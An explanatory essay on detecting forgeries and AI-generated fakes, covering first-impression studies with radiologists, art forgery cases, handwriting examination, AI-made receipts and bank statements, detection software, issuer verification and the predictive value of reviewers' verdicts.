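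A first impression can add something to a careful examination. In the study by Gandomkar and colleagues, each radiologist's rating of how abnormal a cancer seemed after half a second was almost unrelated to the rating the same radiologist gave it in usual viewing. The two judgements apparently drew on different information. When the researchers multiplied the two ratings, accuracy improved by about 3% on average and fell for only two of the 19 radiologists. A document reviewer could borrow the method by writing down a first impression before checking the details. Otherwise, the impression is easy to forget or explain away once the letterhead and dates look correct.

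First impressions can also mislead a careful examiner. Healthy women's mammograms that had seemed more abnormal at a glance also tended to be rated slightly more abnormal in usual viewing, so a false first impression may have contributed to some false alarms.

### How repeatable a first impression is

A first impression is easier to rely on if it stays the same from one viewing to the next. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 breast specialists the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart and for half a second each time. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between a specialist's two sets of ratings, the median score was 0.52. Only 13 of the 39 reached 0.6, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a reliable measure, and three exceeded 0.7.

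Shown pairs of one cancer and one healthy image, the specialists would on average have identified the cancer 73% of the time in the first round and 72% in the second. A specialist could score equally well in both rounds while picking out partly different cancers. When the researchers averaged all 39 people's ratings for each image, the averages were nearly identical in the two rounds. The images contained a consistent signal, but any one person looking for half a second might miss it.

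Gandomkar and colleagues also looked at the strongest impressions. A quarter of the 160 images showed cancer, a quarter came from healthy women, and the rest were earlier images of women who later received a diagnosis. The table shows how many images of each kind were, on average, among the 20 that a specialist rated most abnormal and the 20 rated least abnormal.

| Images | Cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
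| 20 rated most abnormal | 11 | 2 |
| 20 rated least abnormal | 5 | 4 |
| 20 picked at random (calculated) | 5 | 5 |

A strong impression that an image was abnormal was good evidence of cancer. An image with cancer was about five and a half times as likely as a healthy one to be among the 20 rated most abnormal. But the 20 rated most normal contained as many cancers as a random selection would have. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that radiologists should keep searching when an image gives them no sense of abnormality.

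The cancers in this test were difficult to detect, since each had been missed by one of the two radiologists who originally read the case. If the cancers had been more obvious, an impression that a case was normal would probably have been more reliable. But difficult cases are a better comparison for a careful forgery.

More years of experience did not make first impressions more accurate. Specialists who read more screening cases each week did slightly better, as did those who had performed more biopsies in the previous year. A biopsy gives a definite answer, so the link with biopsies would fit Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback. However, the researchers tested many characteristics, so a couple of weak links could easily arise by chance.

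### First impressions of AI-generated pictures

Faces are a good test of whether this ability extends to fakes, because nearly everyone has a lifetime's practice at recognising faces. In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), 38 people judged whether 112 faces were real or fake. The pictures appeared for between about 17 milliseconds and one second.

Even at the shortest viewing time, people correctly judged more than 83% of the real faces and more than 83% of those made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Those rates imply a d′ of at least 1.9, better than the radiologists managed in half a second. But people identified only about 7% of the fakes made with StyleGAN, an older kind of generator, and accuracy on these faces fell with longer viewing. Since people may have called up to 17% of the real faces fake, the StyleGAN faces may have seemed no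 more suspicious than real ones, and possibly less.

They also caught only about 20% of face swaps, in which software puts one person's face into a picture of another. Of the fakes in the experiment, these were the most like matched fakes, because much of each picture is genuine. Accuracy on face swaps did improve with more time, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that people need longer to find subtle flaws.

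The 83% applies to the particular pictures tested and shouldn't be taken as a general rate for recognising AI faces at a glance. It was reported in a short conference abstract and covers only two older versions of Stable Diffusion. Some of the real faces came from research collections of facial expressions, so people may partly have recognised a style of photograph. The contrast between generators is more informative. Given the same fraction of a second, the same people were very good at detecting one kind of fake and accepted almost every example of another as real.

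More ordinary pictures give a less extreme result. Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025) reports how viewing time affected detection in the large image experiment by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues. After their first five images, participants were randomly assigned to one, five, ten or twenty seconds per image, or to no limit. They identified 72% of the AI-generated images in one second, 77% in five and 80% in ten.

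People could therefore detect in one second most of the fakes they could detect in ten. The extra nine seconds let them catch more than a quarter of the fakes they would otherwise have missed, so the longer look is worthwhile. Part of this gain could come from people growing more suspicious of every image, because the figures cover only the AI-generated ones. If accuracy on real photographs stayed at its overall level of 74%, d′ rose from about 1.2 to about 1.5. After ten seconds, people still missed one in five of the fakes, which the researchers had selected as the most realistic.

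A quick impression may also be a reaction to something other than whether a picture is AI-generated, such as how futuristic its design looks. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025), 255 people saw pairs of pictures of cars or buildings and had to quickly pick the AI-generated one. They were right 91% of the time when the AI picture had a futuristic design and the real one a conventional design, but only 55% of the time when this was reversed. They also looked first at the AI picture more often when its design was futuristic.

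People had some ability to detect the AI pictures. If they had judged only by how futuristic a design looked, the two scores would have added up to 100%, not 146%. But they relied heavily on how strange a picture looked, answering "Does this look strange?" instead of "Is this picture AI-generated?" Kahneman and Klein call this kind of error attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing.

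An unusual genuine item can make a reviewer as uneasy as a fake would, like the helicopter photograph that nearly everyone in the quiz by Roca and colleagues rejected as fake. A conventional fake may cause no unease at all.

### Why a matched fake can feel right

Reviewers start to sense that something is wrong when they notice a departure from a pattern they have learned. A matched fake takes much of that pattern from genuine material, so it gives them less to react to. Suppose an archivist has handled thousands of letters from one ministry, and someone uses the ministry's own template to fake another. The layout, seal and reference number look right to her, and they are, but that doesn't show whether the ministry wrote the paragraph in the middle.

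The mammogram experiments give more reason for hope, because if radiologists can sense something abnormal in an image with no visible sign of cancer, an expert might also sense a slight change of texture across a matched fake. Image models often redraw more of a picture than they need to, which might produce such a change. When experts gave considered verdicts, radiologists had some success with matched chest X-rays, but biomedical researchers had none with altered research figures. Neither study was a flash experiment, so they don't show how well the experts would have done on a first impression alone.

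Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why some reviewers' unease deserves more trust than others'. Genuine items from one source are often regular. A ministry uses the same forms for years, so the archivist can learn them through her ordinary work, without ever seeing a fake. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise. On this view, she could be right to feel uneasy about a fake letter even if nobody has warned her about the generator that produced it.

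But she has learned only what is usual. A genuine letter can depart from the pattern because a temporary clerk typed it or the office had run out of headed paper. To learn which departures suggest a fake, she would have to find out which odd letters were fake, and reviewers seldom do. A fake she accepts stays in the archive, and the owner of a genuine letter she rejects may take it elsewhere. She will mostly hear about fakes that somebody caught, perhaps because she was suspicious, so her record looks better than it is. The typhoid doctor's experience also confirmed his judgement without testing it, though in his case this was because he caused the outcomes he predicted.

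Fakes are also less consistent than genuine items, because their flaws change from one generator to the next. Training with feedback can give people the correct answers they otherwise lack, but only for fakes from the generators used in the training.

### The Getty kouros

Two famous art cases show how persuasive an expert's first impression can be. In one, experts distrusted a statue before they had proof against it, and in the other, a leading expert welcomed a forgery.

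A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing nude youth. In 1983 a curator at the J. Paul Getty Museum in California took one, about two metres tall, on approval from Gianfranco Becchina. It came with letters that seemed to show a Swiss resident had owned it for decades. According to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros*, more than thirty experts inspected the statue, and its proportions, among other things, raised reservations. The museum bought it in 1985.

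Some art historians felt that the statue did not look right. Colby College's *Getty Kouros* mentions its "fresh quality" and details that seemed off, such as the fingernails. At first, the scientific evidence supported the statue's authenticity. A geologist had found that the marble came from an ancient Greek quarry and that its surface had a layer that takes hundreds or thousands of years to form naturally. Later work suggested that potato mould could have produced the layer in a couple of months.

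Further tests did not settle the question. Specialists met in Athens in 1992 to discuss the sculpture, which a Getty scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy* called the most closely examined in the history of such research. The museum's conservators reported that they could not reproduce the change in the surface with chemicals, and nobody had found marks of modern tools. But The Art Newspaper (1992) points out that neither result ruled out a very skilful forger.

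The kouros is therefore a weaker example of successful intuition than it may seem, because nobody has proved that it is a forgery. Sande (2017), in *The Getty Kouros and other anomalies*, accepts that its style is inconsistent but proposes that it is an ancient Roman work, perhaps made to stand among older statues in a sanctuary. If she is right, the experts correctly sensed that it was not a Greek statue of about 530 BC, but anyone who concluded that a modern forger had made it was wrong.

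For decades the museum's label described the statue as either a Greek work of about 530 BC or a modern forgery. By April 2018 the museum had moved it from display to storage, according to a newspaper article quoted in Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018).

### The false Vermeer

Abraham Bredius had spent much of his life studying the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer. In 1937, when he was 83, a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate showed him a large painting of Christ with his disciples at Emmaus. Shortly afterwards, according to the website Essential Vermeer, Bredius announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*, a leading art journal. ArtBabble's *Van Meegerens Fake Vermeers* recounts that he considered it Vermeer's crowning masterpiece, and his certificate of authenticity allowed the seller to offer the picture to the art trade.

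The painter was Han van Meegeren, a contemporary of the people he deceived. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen in Rotterdam bought the picture in 1937. According to the museum's *The men at Emmaus*, it learned the truth only after the Second World War, when van Meegeren confessed. The picture is now in the museum's storage.

Van Meegeren painted on a real seventeenth-century canvas and mixed his paint with bakelite, an early plastic that hardened in heat and made the surface look like old paint. He also chose his subject well. Artdaily's *Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen Presents Han Van Meegeren's Fake Vermeers* describes the picture as a missing link between Vermeer's early and late works. To a scholar who thought that something must have come between those works, the picture could feel like a discovery.

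Bredius's field also met Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly. Only a few dozen paintings by Vermeer survive, so there are few examples to learn a pattern from, and an art historian may never find out that an attribution was wrong. Bredius's long study gave him good reason to feel confident about known Vermeers, but he could not learn from it how reliably he would recognise a new imitation.

The taste of the period may also have played a part. Essential Vermeer quotes one explanation, that van Meegeren reinterpreted Vermeer in light of art inspired by Nazi ideology. If so, the style might have seemed natural to people who saw similar art around them and become noticeable only later. Laboratory work has since found a different kind of mistake: the paint contained pigments that did not exist in Vermeer's time, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*.

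### Hindsight and selection in such stories

Once people know that a picture is a forgery, they easily find faults in it and wonder how anyone missed them. They may also remember their own early doubts as stronger than they were. The reservations about the kouros are better evidence than most such memories, since they arose before the purchase. It would help to know how many of the thirty or more experts had reservations, and how often those who did also doubted statues that turned out to be genuine.

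People also tend to tell the stories in which an expert sensed a forgery and was right, because an expert who briefly doubted a genuine statue doesn't make a good story. No one can tell the story of a forgery that still hangs in a museum under a famous name. The Getty itself has a counterexample, a marble head of Achilles that its 1986 handbook praised as one of the few original Greek sculptures in Western collections that scholars could link to a specific monument. The Los Angeles Times' *Getty Museum Decides Its Achilles Head Is a Fake* reports that the museum later decided, after long research, that the head was not a Greek original of the fourth century BC.

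To judge how well unease identifies fakes, we need to count the fakes and genuine items that caused unease, and the fakes and genuine items that did not. Famous stories give a few examples of fakes and almost none of genuine items. Experiments can provide all four counts, so the mammogram figures are better evidence than the kouros, even though they concern cancer rather than forgery.

### When to act on unease

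Unease is a reason to check an item, but its absence is only weak evidence that the item is authentic. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in verdicts on chest X-rays, although these were not first impressions. A matched fake was about four and a half times as likely as a genuine image to be called "AI-generated", but a genuine image was only 1.4 times as likely as a matched fake to be called "real".

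The rule helps only if reviewers feel uneasy more often about fakes than about genuine items. With the altered research figures, they suspected both equally often, so checking the images they suspected would have been no better than checking images at random. An organisation can find out whether its reviewers' unease is useful by testing them on items whose origin it knows. Until then, it should give more weight to unease from someone who has handled many genuine items from the same source than from someone who is new to them.

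A reviewer who feels uneasy about an item should note the feeling before examining the item, then look for longer and try to find the cause. The reviewer should also make a check that doesn't depend on their impression, such as comparing the item with genuine specimens or calling the supposed sender. The nurses' experience shows that failing to find a cause is not a good reason to drop the matter. Unease alone isn't enough to reject an item either, since the cause may be an unusual but genuine feature.

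Such checks should also cover some items that nobody found suspicious, including every item where accepting a fake would do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. When the checks reveal fakes that reviewers had accepted, telling the reviewers gives them feedback they seldom get in ordinary work.

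## Checking against genuine specimens and the record

Reviewers who inspect a doubtful item by itself can only compare it with similar ones they remember. They can learn more by comparing it with genuine specimens, checking whether its details agree, running detection software, asking the claimed source, or examining the original file and its history. The first three checks test the item itself, so a good enough fake can pass them. Asking the source or tracing the file adds more because it draws on records that a forger usually doesn't control.

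### A fake beside a genuine X-ray

Wang and colleagues first had their four radiologists judge X-rays one at a time. They then paired each matched fake that a radiologist had accepted as real with a real X-ray, and asked that radiologist which of the two was AI-generated. The radiologists picked the fake in 79.1% of the pairs with OpenAI's fakes and 84.4% of those with Google's.

Guessing would give 50%, because the radiologists knew that one image in each pair was fake. Their tendency to answer "genuine" also no longer affected their scores, as in any test on pairs. Based on how well they had separated matched fakes from real X-rays the first time, signal detection theory predicts about 74% correct on pairs for OpenAI's fakes and 79% for Google's, even if seeing the images together didn't help. So most of the apparent improvement comes from the format. The comparison probably did help somewhat,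 since the radiologists scored about five points above those predictions on fakes they had missed, which should have been harder than average.

| Radiologist's experience | Matched fakes missed singly, out of 640 | Picked out in pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 362 | 98% |
| 16 years | 447 | 92% |
| 13 years | 316 | 71% |
| 4 years | 565 | 69% |

The radiologist with 20 years' experience had accepted 362 fakes as real and now recognised all but eight of them. This radiologist could evidently see a difference, but had not found it suspicious enough to call an image fake without a real one for comparison. The radiologist with 13 years' experience had missed the fewest fakes, so the ones they missed may have been the most difficult.

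The real X-ray in each pair came from the patient whose disease the fake imitated, so both images showed the same findings. Wang and colleagues point out that hospitals seldom have a matching real image. An insurer might obtain an earlier scan of the same claimant and compare the ribs. This would expose a fake made from somebody else's X-ray, but not one made by altering the claimant's own scan, because the ribs would match.

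### How often handwriting examiners are wrong

Forensic handwriting examiners compare a questioned document with samples by a known writer to decide whether the same person wrote both. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, tested 86 practising examiners, giving each about 100 comparisons over about ten months. Most questioned samples were half a page long, and each came with one to five samples by the known writer. Examiners could answer that the known writer had written the questioned sample, probably had, probably had not, or had not, or they could decline to reach a conclusion.

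| Answer | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by this person | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by this person | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Definite mistakes were rare, partly because examiners often avoided definite answers. They were especially reluctant to rule a writer out. When two people had written the samples, the examiners firmly said so less than a third of the time.

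The 3.1% is the share of all answers, including inconclusive ones, that were definite false matches. Kukucka (2022) objects in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that this treats inconclusive answers as correct. Leaving them out raises the figure to 3.6%, and adding the "probably written" answers raises it to about 9%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues respond that inconclusive answers don't count as correct in their other rates either, and that examiners mean something different by "probably". Both positions are reasonable, but an employer who would act on a "probably" should use the 9% figure.

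Similar handwriting caused many of the errors. Examiners wrongly matched the handwriting of twins 8.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for other pairs of writers. They made 23 definite false matches on one pair of twins, counting repeat tests, and rated 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy. Examiners with at least two years of supervised training gave fewer definite answers than examiners with less training, but a larger share of their definite answers were right.

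These rates are a poor guide to forgery, because everyone in the study wrote naturally, without imitating anyone else or disguising their own hand. The study also included no signatures. An older Australian trial by Bryan Found and Doug Rogers did test signatures. Examiners were right 91.5% of the time when they called a signature forged and 98.2% of the time when they called one genuine, as the US District Court for the District of Arizona noted in *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002). Those percentages depend on how many of the signatures were forged, so they can't be applied to a different mix of documents. Neither test involved AI-made handwriting, and a low error rate with twins or human forgers would not show how well examiners detect handwriting from a model trained on someone's letters.

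Hicklin and colleagues' examiners also worked from digital images. An examiner with the physical document can check the ink and pen pressure, neither of which a generated image has. If an organisation accepts only scans, its examiners can't make these checks.

### The Hitler diaries

Comparison fails if the specimens are fake. In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had acquired Adolf Hitler's diaries, about sixty volumes for which it had paid over nine million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer and forger in Stuttgart, had written them.

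*Stern* had consulted handwriting experts beforehand. They compared a sample of the new material with writing attributed to Hitler and reported that the handwriting matched. But some of the comparison samples came from the collection of Gerd Heidemann, the reporter who had obtained the diaries. Kujau had forged those too, so the experts were right that the same person had written both.

About two weeks after the announcement, the West German federal archives declared the diaries forgeries. Two findings against them did not depend on Hitler's handwriting. Laboratory tests had found a whitening agent in the paper that manufacturers did not use until after the war. Much of the text also came from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, including some of the book's mistakes.

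A reviewer should get specimens from a source that the person offering the item could not have influenced. If someone submits a doubtful letter from a ministry together with two earlier letters from the same office, the earlier letters prove nothing unless the reviewer can find them in the ministry's files or in an archive that received them at the time. This matters more with AI-made fakes, since a model that can produce one convincing letter can produce the supporting ones too.

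### Details that should agree

A reviewer can check whether the details in a document are consistent with each other without having a genuine specimen. The items on a receipt should add up to the total, and the account number on the first page of a bank statement should match the one on the last.

An experiment with receipts suggests that such errors were very common in fakes from 2025. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's models to write 935 shop and restaurant receipts and generate images of them, then mixed these with 300 genuine ones. The fakes were generic because the models worked only from instructions. Thirty people rated how realistic each receipt looked, usually in about 14 seconds. If a rating of 3 out of 5 or lower counts as "fake", they caught 77% of the fakes and rejected 12% of the genuine receipts, a d′ of about 1.9.

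The best of five AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, caught 97% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7% of the genuine documents. It reported wrong sums in 97% of the fakes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people did worse because they can't spot a wrong sum from appearance alone. That explains only part of the difference. When the researchers ignored the fakes that the model had flagged for arithmetic alone, its overall score fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, so it must have detected other problems too, such as implausible addresses. The human raters had also been told to judge appearance, and might have done much better if they had been given a calculator and asked to check the sums.

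The look of a receipt can also lead people to reject a genuine one. When participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected genuine receipts, their reasons included creases, blur and a warped outline, which are all normal in a photograph of a receipt that has been in someone's pocket. Checking the sum would have been quicker and fairer to the customer.

Identity papers must meet stricter standards than receipts because the issuing authority fixes the typeface and the position of every field. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, observes that this leaves generators little room for imprecision. It lists faults such as mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and backgrounds the model did not fully restore. A reviewer with the official specimen can look for these one at a time.

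Many of these faults disappear when the forger edits a genuine file. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 real bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants, but kept the issuers' fonts and layouts and every amount and date.

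Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's papers. Nobody warned them that the papers had been altered. They gave 132 verdicts in total, 115 of them "clear", and mentioned something the editing had caused in only 14.

All 14 involved mismatched numbers. The editing tool had sometimes replaced an account or taxpayer number inconsistently, and the researchers had knowingly left these errors in.

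| Inconsistency in the numbers | Files reviewed | Files where the reviewer reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one document | 23 | 9 |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers caught a good share of the contradictions within a document but very few of those between documents. To find the second kind, someone has to compare details such as the account numbers on a pay stub and a bank statement. Software could do this for every application, but it would raise some false alarms because honest applicants can also have several accounts and old addresses.

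Appearance did not help reviewers spot the fakes. They said parts of several savings statements looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. One reviewer doubted a tax form because its amounts seemed to lack their leading digits, but the real amounts were under a dollar.

The study had only three reviewers, so it can't give a detection rate for the profession, and it included no genuine applications, so it can't give a false alarm rate. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for the whole task and may have been less thorough than a lender's own staff. Ren and colleagues work for a company that sells fraud detection, as do some of the receipt study's researchers. Still, the finding that every useful clue was a mismatch is informative, because the researchers checked each stated reason against the original file.

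A more careful forger would replace each number consistently and remove those clues. Even seeing the original may not expose such a forgery. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people were right only 50.1% of the time about documents in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had replaced a small part, such as a total or a date. Ren and colleagues cite what seems to be the same experiment and describe it as a comparison of forgeries with their originals. If so, participants could presumably see that two receipts had different totals but couldn't tell which total was the original. A comparison helps only when the reviewer knows independently which document is genuine.

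### Detection software

Some detection programs work well on ordinary AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four programs on 1,992 passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, written either by people or by one of four language models. Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse on medium and long passages, and made only slightly more errors on short ones. It also mostly withstood a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Two other commercial programs, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, were less accurate and easier to fool with a humanizer. The fourth, a free program, was too unreliable for any serious decision.

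A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the score above which to call a text AI-written. With a higher threshold, the detector falsely accuses fewer human authors but misses more AI text, as a reviewer does with a stricter criterion. Jabarian and Imas recommend that an organisation decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and then compare how much AI text each program still catches. Only Pangram could keep false accusations to one in 200 and still catch AI text reliably.

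These results do not extend to every matched fake. Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned imitations in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. A publisher can use a detector to screen submissions, but a clean result is poor evidence that the named author wrote a rediscovered chapter.

Detectors do much worse with scientific images. In *AEGIS*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took figures from more than 4,000 biomedical papers and used 25 image generators to produce 8,210 forgeries. Some were new images made from a caption or modelled on a real figure, and others were real figures with one part redrawn. The most accurate of nine specialised detection programs was right 79.5% of the time.

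Even that figure overstates the program's ability. The program scored 44.7% on macro-F1, a measure that gives genuine and forged images equal weight. Together, the two figures imply that it gave almost every image the same answer. That answer was probably "forged", since most of the programs leaned that way, and it was often right because most of the images were forged. Two other programs were right about 74% of the time and scored 65% and 67% on macro-F1, so they are a better guide to what such software could do.

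The programs detected partly redrawn figures less reliably than wholly generated ones. Their accuracy also fell sharply after the researchers blurred, resized or compressed the images. Journals compress images too, and Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who looks for fraud in published papers, says in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that by the time a figure appears in print, it has lost the fine detail that could show it was fake. The two programs she uses, ImageTwin and Proofig, compare figures with millions of published ones. They are good at finding reused images but have trouble with AI-made ones.

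Such a search might still expose some matched fakes, because a figure that a model altered may resemble its published source closely enough to turn up as a duplicate. It would fail if the source was never published or if the model redrew too much of it.

Detectors trained mainly on photographs also do worse on documents, according to *Beyond Natural Images* (2026). Older programs for finding tampered documents look for sharp edges around the altered area, and AI editing can remove those edges. Newer software may catch up. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.8% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, which fooled many older detectors. That result comes from the developers' own test. A buyer should ask for a test on the kind of document the organisation receives, at the quality it usually arrives in.

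Software also can't determine whether a use of AI was dishonest. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist quoted by Times Higher Education, gives the example of a real photograph sharpened or relit with AI. The picture is partly AI-generated but may still be an honest record. He would use a detector to choose which images to investigate, but never as the only basis for an accusation.

### Asking the claimed source

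Suppose an employee claims hotel expenses and submits a photograph of the bill. The bill shows three nights at £118 and three breakfasts at £14, for a total of £396, including £66 of value added tax at 20%.

The paper is creased and slightly blurred, which is normal. The logo, typeface and layout match those on a bill the finance department has from a colleague's trip to the same hotel last year. The sums are right: three nights cost £354, breakfasts add £42, and a sixth of £396 is £66. A detection program gives the photograph a low score.

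None of this rules out a matched fake. The employee could have stayed two nights, received a genuine bill for £264 and asked an image model to change the number of nights and the amounts. The logo and layout would be the hotel's own, and the sums would be right because the employee had worked them out in advance.

The next step is to check other records for traces of the stay. The employee's train ticket or calendar may show a return after the second night. A card statement would show how much the hotel charged, but it should come directly from the card company because a statement is as easy to edit as a bill.

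Finally, the reviewer calls the hotel. The number should come from the hotel's own website or the company's records, because a forger can print any number on a bill. It is better to ask for the invoice total than to ask whether £396 is correct, since a busy receptionist may simply agree. If the hotel won't discuss a guest's bill, the employee can ask it to send a copy straight to the finance department. The hotel's copy shows £264, because even a skilful edit to the photograph doesn't change the hotel's records.

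Unlike the other checks, confirming a document with its issuer does not depend on the quality of the fake, because the reviewer relies on the issuer's record instead of the document. A university can confirm a degree this way, and a hospital can confirm a scan. Ren and colleagues recommend issuer-confirmed records for loan applications, though their experiment did not test how many of the altered files this would have caught.

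Checking with the issuer also has limits. The issuer may have shut down or lost its files. It may confirm only that an invoice with that number exists, so the copy could still show a different total. A genuine record can also be wrong. For example, if a hotel receptionist entered an extra night by mistake, the hotel will confirm the incorrect bill.

Calling every issuer would take too long for small claims. In 2025 advice from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, one contributor argues that AI-made receipts mainly endanger organisations that approve claims without proper review, and adds that they had not yet seen one that would fool them. This is weak reassurance, since people rarely learn which fakes fooled them. Checking a random sample of accepted claims with the issuers would be more informative.

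### Original files and signed records

Sometimes nobody can confirm an item, because the claimed source is a private person or a camera that happened to be there. A reviewer can then ask for the original file and an account of how it got from its maker to the reviewer.

An original file often contains more than the visible page. In the loan experiment, the real owner's name was still in the bookmarks of some altered pay stubs and in two of the filenames. None of the reviewers mentioned the name, and their software may not have displayed the bookmarks. A printout or screenshot would not have included the bookmarks. Gu similarly advises journals investigating a figure to look beyond the final compressed image. They could ask for the microscope's files and the neighbouring images from the same session, which would take more work to fake than a single picture.

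But someone can edit the hidden information in a file as well as the visible part. Signed provenance records are designed to reveal such edits. When a camera or program saves a file, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which device or organisation signed the file and whether the content has changed since. Content Credentials, a widely supported system of this kind, can also record later edits, each with its own signature.

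A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but it doesn't prove that the content is genuine. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake, and a forger who obtains a secret key can sign anything. Signed documents can also have technical weaknesses, and Ren and colleagues cite research on ways to hide and replace content in signed PDFs.

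Missing signatures are a more common problem. Most genuine files have none because the device that made them doesn't support signing, and signed files often lose their signatures when someone takes a screenshot or uploads them to a website that removes them. A missing signature is therefore little evidence of a fake, unless the claimed source always signs its files. If a bank signs every statement it issues, an unsigned statement in its name is a reason to call the bank.

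Wang and colleagues suggest that hospitals store hashes of their X-rays and log each transfer. An insurer could then ask the hospital to compare the hash of a claimant's file with the stored one. A match would show that the file was identical to the hospital's, but a mismatch would not prove that it was fake, because saving an image in another format also changes its hash.

### Proposed rules for American courts

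In US federal courts, the party offering an item as evidence only has to show that a reasonable jury could find it authentic. Testimony from someone who recognises the voice on a recording can be enough, and a good voice clone could fool that witness.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering two changes. Under draft Rule 901(c), which deals with suspected fakes, the party objecting to an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that generative AI had fabricated at least part of it. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to evidence that openly comes from a machine, such as a program's analysis of a video, when no expert testifies about it. Rule 707 would therefore do little about a fake that someone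 presents as an ordinary photograph.

Both proposals were still under consideration in late November 2026, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier think the two rules don't go far enough. Their own proposal requires only a specific reason for suspicion. It would help someone who can't point to anything suspicious in a matched fake itself but knows, for instance, that they were abroad on the day of the alleged recording. It would also mean more work for honest parties, who would more often need the original file or a witness who could explain where it had been.

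## Turning reviewers' verdicts into a decision

Once a reviewer has called an item fake, someone has to decide whether to reject it, investigate it or accept it anyway. That decision should depend on how likely the item is to be fake, which the reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate alone don't determine. With the same two rates, a reviewer's "fake" verdicts can be nearly always right in one set of items and nearly always wrong in another.

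### Predictive value

The predictive value of a "fake" verdict is the probability that the item is fake. It depends on prevalence, the share of fakes among the items reviewed. The radiologists tested by Wang and colleagues caught 45% of the fakes and called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake.

Suppose the reviewers see 1,000 X-rays, of which 800 are fakes, the same share as in the experiment. They label 360 of the fakes and 15 of the 200 genuine X-rays as fake, so 96% of their 375 "fake" verdicts are right. They label the other 625 X-rays as genuine, but 440 of those, about 70%, are fakes.

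Now suppose an insurer receives 10,000 X-rays, of which only 100 are fakes. At the same rates, reviewers catch 45 of the fakes but also call 752 of the 9,900 genuine X-rays fake. Only 45 of their 797 "fake" verdicts, about 6%, are right. Of the 9,203 X-rays they judge genuine, 55 are fakes, or about 0.6%.

| Prevalence | "Fake" verdicts that are right | Passed items that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 70% |
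| 50% | 86% | 37% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.6% |

The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability:

predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) ÷ [hit rate × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the fakes that reviewers called fake, as a share of all items. The denominator adds the genuine items they called fake, also as a share of all items. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.0752), or about 0.056.

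Odds are often easier to work with. These radiologists were 5.9 times as likely to call a fake "fake" as to call a genuine X-ray "fake" (45 ÷ 7.6), so a "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that an X-ray is fake by 5.9 at any prevalence. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 6 to 99. A "genuine" verdict multiplies the odds by about 0.6, which is a small change. For the insurer, it raises the chance that an X-ray is genuine from 99% to about 99.4%.

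An organisation seldom knows the prevalence of fakes among its items, but it can estimate it by checking a random sample with the issuers. If none of 300 sampled items is fake, the prevalence is probably below 1%.

### People miss more when fakes are rare

These calculations assume that reviewers perform equally well however rare fakes are, but experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up their searches sooner.

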